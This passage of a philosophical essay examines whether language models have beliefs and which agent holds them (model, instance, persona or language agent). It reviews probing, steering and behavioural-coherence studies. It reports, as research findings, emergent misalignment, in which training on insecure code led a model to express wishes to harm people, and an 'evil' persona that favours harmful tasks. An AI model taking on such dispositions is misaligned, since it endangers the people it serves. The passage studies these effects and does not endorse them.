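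This finding gives less support to the claim that the content comes from an agent. One set of labels worked better than the other because of something inside the network, regardless of who was studying it. Shea could say that the states represent ownership because their correlation with ownership explains the network's success. "Mine" here means "belonging to whoever moves next", since the network predicts the moves of both sides in turn and has no side of its own. If the content is borrowed, it comes from the task of predicting moves, and that task doesn't require anyone who cares about winning.

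*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz 2025) describes how researchers can narrow down which label fits a pattern of activity inside a model. Researchers studying Claude 3 Sonnet found a pattern that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. These responses alone don't settle whether the pattern stands for that bridge, for bridges in general or for famous landmarks. So the researchers checked that only the Golden Gate Bridge produces the strongest response. They also amplified the pattern, and the model brought up the bridge constantly, even when someone asked about the most calorific food at McDonald's.

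We can separate "bridge" from "Golden Gate Bridge" by showing the model another bridge. Separating "true" from "accepted by experts" is harder, because we would need to identify true sentences that experts reject. Researchers train and test their probes on settled facts, so the two labels nearly always agree.

### Paris or New York

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by counting an inner state as a belief if it guides what the model does, whether or not it is correct. In a typical prompt, they tell the model that the BBC gives New York as the capital of France, then ask it what the capital is. The model reasons in writing before giving a final answer, and the researchers look for representations of Paris and New York in its activations during that reasoning.

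Instead of training a probe, they let the model decode itself. They copy an activation into a separate run of the same model, where it replaces the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then writes about Paris, they score that activation 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. The dominance of a belief b during a response g is its average score:

BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(hᵢˡ, b)

- |g| is the number of tokens in the response and L is the number of layers.
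- hᵢˡ is the activation at token i and layer l.
- ψ is 1 if b can be decoded from that activation and 0 if it can't.

In practice, the researchers used a band of middle and upper layers, and only those tokens where at least one of the two answers appeared. They subtracted the dominance of the wrong answer from that of the right one, so a positive result favours the right answer. They studied two models, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, and used only questions that each model got right when nothing contradicted it. The table gives the median difference for 300 factual questions:

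| What the prompt adds | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the wrong answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The wrong answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The wrong answer, from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The wrong answer, from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The wrong answer, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
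| The wrong answer, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Merely mentioning the wrong answer had a much smaller effect than asserting it, so the measure isn't just a count of the words in the prompt. The difference also tended to be positive when a model gave the right answer and negative when it gave the wrong one. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, when the models had to identify what a pronoun referred to, as in "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen".

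To test whether these states drive the answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found an activation that encoded the answer the model had *not* chosen. They added it repeatedly while the model reasoned, stopping just before the final answer. This shifted the balance toward the rejected answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, though the model did not necessarily switch answers. The rate depended on the model, the task and the answer they amplified.

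This is good evidence that the states have effects, but it is less clear that they are beliefs. A representation of Paris is neither true nor false until something connects it with being the capital of France. A model that spent a paragraph explaining why New York can't be the capital would also have New York among its activations. The researchers average over the whole response partly so that brief mentions will count for little, but averaging wouldn't discount a long rebuttal in the same way. They also leave it to later work to compare these inner states with the text the model is writing at the time. Until someone does, we can't say how much the method reveals that we couldn't learn from reading the model's reasoning.

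Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tested whether the models could report on these states. They showed a model 30 questions, each with a number from 1 to 3 for how dominant one of the answers had been, without explaining what the numbers meant. The model then had to supply the number for new questions. On factual questions, the two models were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Llama did hardly better than chance on pronouns. When the researchers inserted a representation of the wrong answer into factual questions, Gemma put that answer at the highest level in 47% of its reports, up from 17%. The wording of the questions had not changed, so the reports, though poor, depend on something besides the text.

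### Contents that a model can report

Perhaps an inner content belongs to the agent when the agent can report it. Dennett's 1978 model worked this way, with a buffer memory that supplied the speech unit. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience, where it means a shared store that many specialised processes can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the idea by contrasting posture, which our brains adjust without our noticing, with a plan to go shopping, which we can describe and think over.

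Their method estimates which words an activation disposes the model to say, either now or later. For each layer l, they calculate:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

Jₗ is a derivative averaged over a thousand varied prompts. It measures how much a small change to an activation at layer l would change the final layer, at that token or a later one. Multiplying an activation by Jₗ and converting the result into scores for words gives a short, readable list. Because Jₗ is an average, the list reflects what the activation would generally lead the model to say, though the model may not say it on this occasion.

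The patterns that the method picks out did more than prepare words for output. When researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, the method revealed 9 and then 7. When the model read fabricated search results, the method revealed words such as "fake" and "fraud", even if the model's answer didn't mention them. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) note in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that these patterns account for less than 10% of the variation in any layer. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning.

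One experiment shows the division especially clearly. While the model was reading a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced the reportable pattern for Spanish with the one for French. Asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. It gave "Bonjour" as the language's word for "hello" and the franc as the country's old currency. But when it continued the passage, it wrote in Spanish.

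The model's answers and its writing give conflicting evidence about what it took the language to be. Stich's distinction between beliefs and subdoxastic states fits this case. The reportable pattern combines freely with other information, such as facts about currencies, while whatever keeps the model writing in Spanish is neither reportable nor freely combined in this way. Gurnee and colleagues have apparently found a difference of this kind in an artificial network that nobody built to have one. However, both kinds of state can belong to a part of the agent, so the distinction doesn't make the reportable content the agent's own.

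De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble have no reason to treat report as special, since a frog reports nothing and yet the whole frog, not some part of it, sees the fly. On their view, both patterns have borrowed content because both help the model deal with a Spanish text. A better reason to credit the model as a whole with the reportable content is that so many of its abilities draw on it. Changing one pattern altered a greeting, a currency and the name of a language at once. But, as with Dennett's buffer, this doesn't explain why the pattern is about Spanish.

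The method also yields words rather than claims, so "fake" might mark a judgement that the search results are fake, or only a suspicion. Gurnee and colleagues found that the reportable patterns change when developers train a model to act as an assistant. After this training, the patterns include the Assistant's reactions to a user's message, and when the model plays another character, they mark its replies as fictional. So if these patterns have contents, it isn't obvious whose contents they are.

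Anthropic, which makes Claude, published this research and invited the commentary on it. The commentary includes Nanda's independent replication of some of the findings on another model. Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory inspired the work, are enthusiastic but warn against close comparisons with people because the model has no body and no lasting memory of events.

### Belief or acceptance?

A lawyer may defend her client on the basis that he is innocent, whatever she privately thinks. In court she reasons from his innocence and says nothing that conflicts with it, but she doesn't rely on it elsewhere. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1992) called this attitude acceptance. Friedman and Duede argue that, in a language model, a state of this kind could meet all the usual conditions for belief. It affects the model's outputs, may occur across many subjects, and has to be fairly coherent.

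Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by how each changes. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across settings, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. To tell which attitude someone has, we vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see what difference each makes. A probe trained on sentences labeled "true" and "false" isn't built to detect this distinction, and Friedman and Duede doubt that anyone yet knows how to design a dataset that would allow a probe to do so.

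The figures from Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues allow a rough version of the test, although they didn't collect them for that purpose. Naming a reliable source instead of an unreliable one changes the model's evidence, while telling the model to defer to the user instead of to its own knowledge changes its task. In Gemma, changing the source moved the median by 0.18 and changing the instruction moved it by nearly 0.5. In Llama, the shifts were 0.07 and 0.14. In both models, the state that the researchers call a belief responded more to instructions than to evidence, as we would expect of acceptance. The comparison is only suggestive, because an instruction to treat someone as authoritative might itself count as evidence that they know the answer, and even an encyclopedia is weak evidence that the capital of France is New York.

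Some philosophers think that human beliefs are fragmented, so that a person can have a belief in one setting and lack it in another. If they are right, a state that appears only in some contexts might still be a belief. Friedman and Duede conclude that we have to observe a system in many settings before we can say which kind of state it has.

Friedman and Duede take their approach from neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that researchers couldn't understand the brain by studying its circuits without also studying behaviour carefully. Friedman and Duede want research on language models to start from behaviour too, across settings that vary in their practical and factual details. They would keep probes and similar tools as part of this work, not as a substitute for it.

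Goldstein and Levinstein, quoted by Friedman and Duede, give the representationalist reply that behavioural evidence about language models is limited but "we have perfect internal access" to them. Herrmann and Levinstein looked for beliefs in the models' internal states for the same reason. They wrote in 2024 that language models do no long-term planning and can affect the world only through text. People have since given such models software tools and long tasks, so there is now much more behaviour to study, which somewhat weakens the claim that behavioural evidence is limited.

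Researchers can read every number in a language model, but they can't tell from the numbers alone what the model's states represent. Beer had complete access to his agent's fourteen neurons, and he still began by watching what the agent did. Access does let researchers run the same model in a thousand settings and alter a single state in each. This makes the experiments that Friedman and Duede ask for far easier than they would be with people, but researchers still need to do them.

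Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for inner representation, including carrying information, affecting behaviour, and arising from a process of selection, which they think training supplies. But they also say that nearly every theory explains belief by combining inner representations with dispositions to act. They leave open whether language models have stable enough dispositions, because the evidence, some of it from games, is suggestive but not decisive. They disagree with Friedman and Duede mainly about whether to begin with inner representations.

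A representationalist can still insist that the difference between belief and acceptance is internal. If two models respond differently to the same series of prompts, something inside them must differ, and careful work might find it. That seems right, and finding it would be an important discovery. But we would call one inner state a belief and the other an acceptance because of how each model behaved when the stakes changed, and we could not tell from the activations alone which was which.

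## Can beliefs be read from behaviour, and which agent would have them?

Friedman and Duede want behaviour to guide the search for belief-like states inside a language model. Interpretationists think we can credit a system with beliefs before that search has found anything. On their view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well enough by ascribing them and assuming that it is rational.

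Dennett illustrated the idea with a complaint a programmer once made to him about a rival's chess program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none of them amounted to "I should get my queen out early". The habit emerged from how its computations interacted.

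Dennett told this story against Fodor, for whom a belief is a relation to an inner representation with the same content. Fodor replied that a machine needn't contain explicit rules of play, but must represent the positions its moves lead to in order to compare them. This reply saves much of his theory, since he mainly wanted to explain how one thought leads to another, but it doesn't identify anything inside the program with the content the programmer described. Either the description was false, which is hard to accept when it predicted so well, or a system can have an attitude without having an inner state with the same content.

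The second option suits de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble. They hold that content belongs to agents first, so they need an account of an agent's content that doesn't start from its inner states. Interpretationism is such an account, because it starts from what the whole program does on the board.

### A table of every conversation

Ned Block raised the standard objection to reading beliefs from behaviour in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types its next line. For that hour, we could predict the machine's behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it as well as we predict our friends' behaviour, but Block thought it would have about as much intelligence as a toaster.

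The easiest reply is that nobody could build such a machine. If a conversation had only twenty turns, with a thousand sensible things to say at each, the table would need 10⁶⁰ entries, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block didn't need the machine to be buildable, since a theory of what belief *is* should also be right about machines that are merely possible. But the reply does help if the question is only when it is reasonable to ascribe beliefs to an actual machine, because a machine of practical size can't store all its answers separately and has to produce many of them from something they have in common.

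Block himself attributed the table's good sense to the people who filled it in. An interpretationist can agree, but only by admitting that the origin of behaviour matters as well as how well we can predict it. Some interpretationists would rather accept that the table has beliefs. Others add a condition on a system's inner workings. This excludes the table, but behaviour then becomes evidence of belief and no longer settles the question. The interpretation maps of Virgo and colleagues wouldn't supply such a condition, because each of the table's states records the whole conversation so far, and an observer could consistently assign it whatever beliefs would be rational at that point.

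### One number for sixteen answers

A language model is far too small to be Block's table, but it might still give unconnected answers to related questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models to see whether a single number inferred from some of a model's answers about a case predicts its other answers about that case.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to identify the secret werewolves, and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it predicts which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

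The model answered 16 prompts about each case. Three asked how likely something was: as a number, on a five-point scale and as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these simply asked whether to screen the patient, for example, and the other twelve expressed four decision rules in three ways each. The following instructions all express the same rule:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
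- Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen, treating a missed case as four times as costly as an unnecessary screening.

If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth accepting when 4p > 1 − p, which means p > 0.2. The costs in the third instruction give the same threshold.

For each yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder used this equation:

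logit P(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z)

- z is the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the patient has the disease. Each case has one value of z, which has to serve for all 16 prompts.
- logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)). It is negative when z is below 0.5 and positive when z is above it.
- β is a positive number that sets how sharply the answer depends on z.
- α shifts the threshold, which is the value of z at which yes and no are equally likely. This happens where logit(z) = −α/β.

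Suppose a model applies the 20% rule correctly, so that its threshold is 0.2, and z for one patient is 0.3. Its answer is yes 63% of the time if β is 1, and 90% of the time if β is 4. When the output is a numerical probability instead, Smolin and Wilder treat that number as varying around z itself, which ties the scale of z to probabilities.

Thirteen yes-or-no decisions can come out in 8,192 ways. A model that based them all on a single number z, followed every rule exactly, and had a fixed threshold for the plain decision could produce at most six of these, because its five thresholds divide the possible values of z into six ranges.

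Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations on some cases and tested them on new ones. They inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which measures how often the predictions correctly rank two patients when, for instance, the model would screen one and not the other. Guessing scores 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. The strongest models came close to applying a fixed threshold. Scores were much lower for less capable models, whose answers moved in the right direction as z rose, but only weakly and noisily.

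Question framing also affected weaker models more. They often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the strongest models, Smolin and Wilder's predictions remained accurate on a framing or domain they had left out of the fitting. One stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Adding a second hidden number to the equations brought no detectable improvement.

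These results show that capable models give coherent answers, at least to one-off questions about which of two possibilities is true. They are less informative about what z represents. A model that judged patients by age alone could give 16 coherent answers. We would say it had beliefs about kidney disease, although poor ones, because every prompt mentioned kidney disease in English. As with probes, the researchers supply the content through their sentences. An interpretationist can reply that a system that bets and screens as if disease had a certain probability has done what we expect of anyone who believes it has that probability.

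Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a belief must rest on a particular kind of inner state, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. They suggest that researchers can use a precise account of behaviour to work out what an inner mechanism would have to explain.

### Model or instance?

The model gave its 16 answers in 16 separate runs, which shared only its weights and the description of the case. If there is one belief behind the answers, it seems to belong to the model rather than to any instance, since an instance is a model together with one particular text.

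Smolin and Wilder's last experiment complicates this. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it can reason about the same case differently on different occasions. They took 30 cases from each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case. They then asked five times for a probability after each piece, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. For each case, they calculated:

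share explained by the reasoning = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

V₁ is the variance between the pieces of reasoning, and V₂ is the variance among answers that follow the same piece. V₁ was typically about half of the total. Instances that had read the same reasoning therefore agreed with one another more than with instances that had reasoned differently.

In a second version, the models answered all 16 prompts after each piece of reasoning. A value of z inferred from some of the answers after one piece usually predicted the other answers after that piece better than it predicted answers after a different piece, sometimes much better. It still predicted answers after a different piece with some success.

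The calculation covers only variation within a case, so we shouldn't conclude from it that half of a belief belongs to the instance. If all the answers for one patient lay between 18% and 22%, and all those for another between 78% and 82%, the reasoning could still explain half the variation for each patient, even though the instances agreed about everything important. Smolin and Wilder conclude that instances of the same model tend to have similar beliefs, but that it is sometimes useful to tell them apart.

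### What we talk to

A user seems to be talking to one thing, which remembers what she said a minute ago. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes that thing as a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, whether or not the belief is real.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews Chalmers's reasons for thinking that this quasi-agent is neither the model nor a machine that runs it. The model is an abstract function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently from one conversation to the next. The machine may change during a conversation, since a computer in New York may process one message and a computer in Texas the next, and each may be handling many conversations at once. The instance survives these moves between computers,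 but if a company switches models in the middle of a conversation, one instance ends and another starts. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

His third reason for rejecting the model is weaker for beliefs than for values. Models can be made to play very different characters, but Smolin and Wilder found that a capable model's degrees of belief about unfamiliar patients are fairly stable from run to run.

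Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation with the next, and that this is too little to make a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin answer that a model also passes internal information forward from each token to later ones. They calculate that when Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, it can draw on 64,000 links to earlier positions. Some of this information resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began writing the line, and then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

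Birch could reply that this information adds nothing independent of the transcript, since the same model can recompute all of it from the text. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this happens whenever a conversation moves to another computer. They think an instance can survive the move, because the model recreates the same inner states. A different model would create its own states, and might finish the couplet with "a lifelong habit" instead. They conclude that a change of model probably brings a new mind, which favours the instance over the thread. This is less persuasive if we care only about quasi-beliefs, because someone who continues the conversation may find that the new model's behaviour supports almost all the same ascriptions.

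### The character and its author

Another candidate is the persona. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author who can write many characters. In its first stage of training, a model learns to continue all kinds of text. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, for example, it has to work out what each rival wants and believes. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, which is mainly what users interact with. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to ascribe beliefs to the Assistant, but that it may be a mistake to ascribe them to the model.

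The evidence Marks and colleagues give includes an effect called emergent misalignment. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly puts flaws in a customer's code is probably malicious, so the training made the Assistant more like a malicious person. When the researchers changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, the effect disappeared, because writing such code now showed only that the Assistant followed instructions.

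We can predict an actor partly from her character's beliefs, but the actor also has her own. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) gives the example of Roberta, who plays a ruthless queen in Dungeons and Dragons. The queen thinks life was better before bards came to court. Roberta wants to enjoy the game, and her beliefs are about what the queen would say. Marks and colleagues don't know whether a language model has anything corresponding to Roberta. The model may have goals of its own, separate from the character's, or it may be more like a simulation engine with no goals.

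Whichever is right, the Assistant differs from an ordinary fictional character because people act on what it tells them, whereas a rival in a story can deceive only other characters. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble would consider this important, since it means that the Assistant interacts with an environment outside the text.

Beckmann and Butlin count a character as a persona only if it has a stable set of dispositions that we can recognise when the character reappears. They cite a study in which three models each played 275 roles. In one of the models, four dimensions captured 70% of the differences in its activations between roles, so the range of characters may be less chaotic than it looks. Besides the Assistant, they find signs of a persistent "evil" persona and of one that Chalmers calls Aura, which claims to be conscious and sometimes appears in long conversations.

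They also edited a model's stored activations after it had adopted the Aura persona, changing only those for its own earlier replies and leaving the text alone. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a ghost in the machine in all ten trials before the edit and a language model in all ten afterwards. This was a small test on one model, but it shows that a persona can persist through inner states as well as through the text.

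Beckmann and Butlin propose two views on the basis of this research. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of an instance during which one persona is active. On the model-persona view, it consists of all the mechanisms in a running model that produce a certain persona, so the same Aura can return in a new conversation. The candidates give different answers about when we are still dealing with the same individual:

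| Candidate | New conversation, same model and persona | New model in mid-conversation | New persona in mid-conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Same | Different | Same |
| Instance | Different | Different | Same |
| Thread | Different | Same | Same |
| Instance-persona | Different | Different | Different |
| Model-persona | Same | Different | Different |

They think the instance and the two persona views are all serious candidates. They support the instance view by comparing a change of persona with the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed radically after an iron rod went through his brain. We normally think that one man lived through the accident with his memories intact, even though people said he was "no longer Gage". A persona that appears halfway through a conversation also inherits what came before. They support the persona views by pointing out that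 an instance that changes from helpful to hostile has no single set of values from which we could predict its behaviour. Interpretationists should find this persuasive, because they choose among candidates by which ascriptions best predict behaviour.

### Darwin and the aether

If a persona has beliefs, a model that plays Charles Darwin might believe what Darwin believed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this with ten historical figures and five typical characters from past eras. For each one, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that light waves travel through a luminiferous aether, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

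They gave the models these characters in four ways: describing the character in the prompt, supplying biographical facts, training on 300 answers in character, and deeper character training based on a written account of the character's outlook. For comparison, they also trained models to show emergent misalignment. A linear probe then measured how strongly the model represented each statement as true, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

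In two further tests, the researchers made the model assert a false claim. They then either told it that many experts disagreed, to see whether it would stand by the claim, or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
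| Deeper character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the misaligned model was tested on different claims and its probe score is for statements that deny or praise historical atrocities. Sturgeon and colleagues also report 0.124 elsewhere as a gap between the two kinds of false statement. Still, training on answers in character clearly changed what the model said far more than anything else did. Prompts and biographical facts had similarly little effect on the probe. The model often gave up Darwin's claim while still talking like Darwin, although in 64.9% of cases it stood by claims that were both true and accepted in the character's time.

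An interpretationist shouldn't say that this model contains a Darwin who believes in the aether, because ascribing that belief predicts the model's behaviour poorly. We predict the model better by treating it as something like Roberta, who knows the part but doesn't rely on it. After the deeper training, ascribing the belief predicts behaviour much better, so an interpretationist has a reason to accept it even though the probe score has risen only slightly. A representationalist would hesitate, because Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may respond to plausibility or coherence instead of belief, and a statement's probe score correlated only weakly with whether the model defended it (r = 0.21).

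In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report much larger inner changes. They found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's internal representations that separates factual from non-factual answers, then replayed conversations in which a model comes to claim that it is conscious, or a god. By the end, answers that had started on the non-factual side had moved to the factual side, while basic science facts stayed roughly where they were. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Stories that were plainly fiction had much less effect.

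The two studies used different models, and Lampinen and colleagues tested claims that were the topic of the conversation, often claims about the speaker. Where the activations are read may also matter. Lampinen and colleagues read them during the model's own answers, while Sturgeon and colleagues placed their statements in the user's message. Beckmann and Butlin found signs that a model represents the user there instead of its own persona. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements into the model's turn.

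### An agent that keeps notes

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend a larger candidate for having beliefs, the language agent, which is a program that repeatedly calls on a language model and keeps a written record of events and its plans. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town with 25 such agents. The program stored each agent's observations as English sentences and gave the model the ones that seemed recent, important and relevant. The model then wrote conclusions and plans, which the program also stored. When the researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, it invited others, and some of them came.

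Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the sentences stored in a language agent play the roles of beliefs, desires and plans. The agent acts on its plans and revises them when it learns something new, so we can predict it much as we predict people. If this argument is right, representationalists and interpretationists may be able to agree about language agents, because the states we use to predict the agent's behaviour are also written down inside the system.

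The notes can't contain everything the agent believes. An agent with the note "the shop has milk" will go there for milk only if the model already associates shops with buying things. So most of what we would ascribe to the agent is still in the model's weights, where it is as hard to find as before. The notes also get their meaning from English, like John's shopping list, but the agent itself uses them to decide what to do. If someone replaced "the shop is open" with "the shop is closed", the agent would stay at home.

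This candidate fits de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble's idea of an agent better than a single conversation does. It has surroundings in which its actions succeed or fail, and its memory can carry over from one task to the next. It might survive a change of model if it kept its notes, although a new model could read them differently.

### One inner state, several agents

A language model may use the same inner state while playing different characters. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks, and trained a linear probe on its activations to predict how much the Assistant favoured each task. The probe gave harmless tasks higher scores than harmful ones. When a prompt turned the model into an evil character, the same probe gave harmful tasks higher scores. Its scores correlated modestly with the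 evil character's preferences (r = 0.24), even though those preferences had a slight negative correlation with the Assistant's (r = −0.15). When the researchers shifted the activations for one task along the probe's direction and those for the other task against it, the model chose the first task about 95% of the time, on average across six characters. Reversing the shifts reduced this to about 5%.

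De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble never discussed a state that serves several candidate agents, so applying their view here is an inference, and they might reject it. If the state always got its content from the Assistant, it would always mean that a task is good by the Assistant's standards. The evil character's choices would then rest on a constant mistake, even though the state plays the same role for both. It is more plausible that the state gets its content from whichever persona is active, so its meaning changes from "good by the Assistant's standards" to "good by the evil character's standards" when the evil character takes over.

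If we treat the whole model as the agent, the state can keep a single meaning, roughly "what the current character favours", much as the Othello network represents discs as belonging to the player about to move. The two readings are compatible. Suppose John and his flatmate share a shopping list that says "my usual milk". The words mean the same thing whoever reads them, but they refer to one milk when John reads them and another when his flatmate does. Similarly, the state could have a constant meaning because of its role in the model and a more specific content because of the current persona. The specific content would be borrowed from the persona only if the persona really is an agent.

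For many states, we wouldn't have to choose which agent has the belief. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, basic science facts kept roughly the same status whichever part the model was playing, so a state that marks them as true would have the same content for every candidate agent. The choice matters for states whose role changes with the speaker. When a probe labels a claim "true" during the argument about consciousness, a more accurate label would be "true according to the side now speaking".

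Identifying personas by their inner states and then explaining those states by the personas looks circular, but this is harmless if researchers can recognise a persona from what it says and does before they look inside, as they did with emergent misalignment. Beer likewise watched an agent before examining its neurons.

Theories that ground content in function also have to identify the relevant agent, because they must say whose success gave a state its function. A model's first training rewarded it for predicting what all sorts of characters would write, and later training rewarded the Assistant's answers. Neither rewarded the evil character for getting what it wanted. Shea could therefore assign the preference state the constant meaning, since tracking what the current character favours helps to predict the character's words, and he wouldn't need to treat any persona as an agent. De Pinedo-Garcia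 and Noble's account does require an agent. If none of the model, the instance, the persona and the language agent qualifies, then on their account these states can't get content from anything inside the machine, and any content they have must come from the people who wrote the text and the people who read it.
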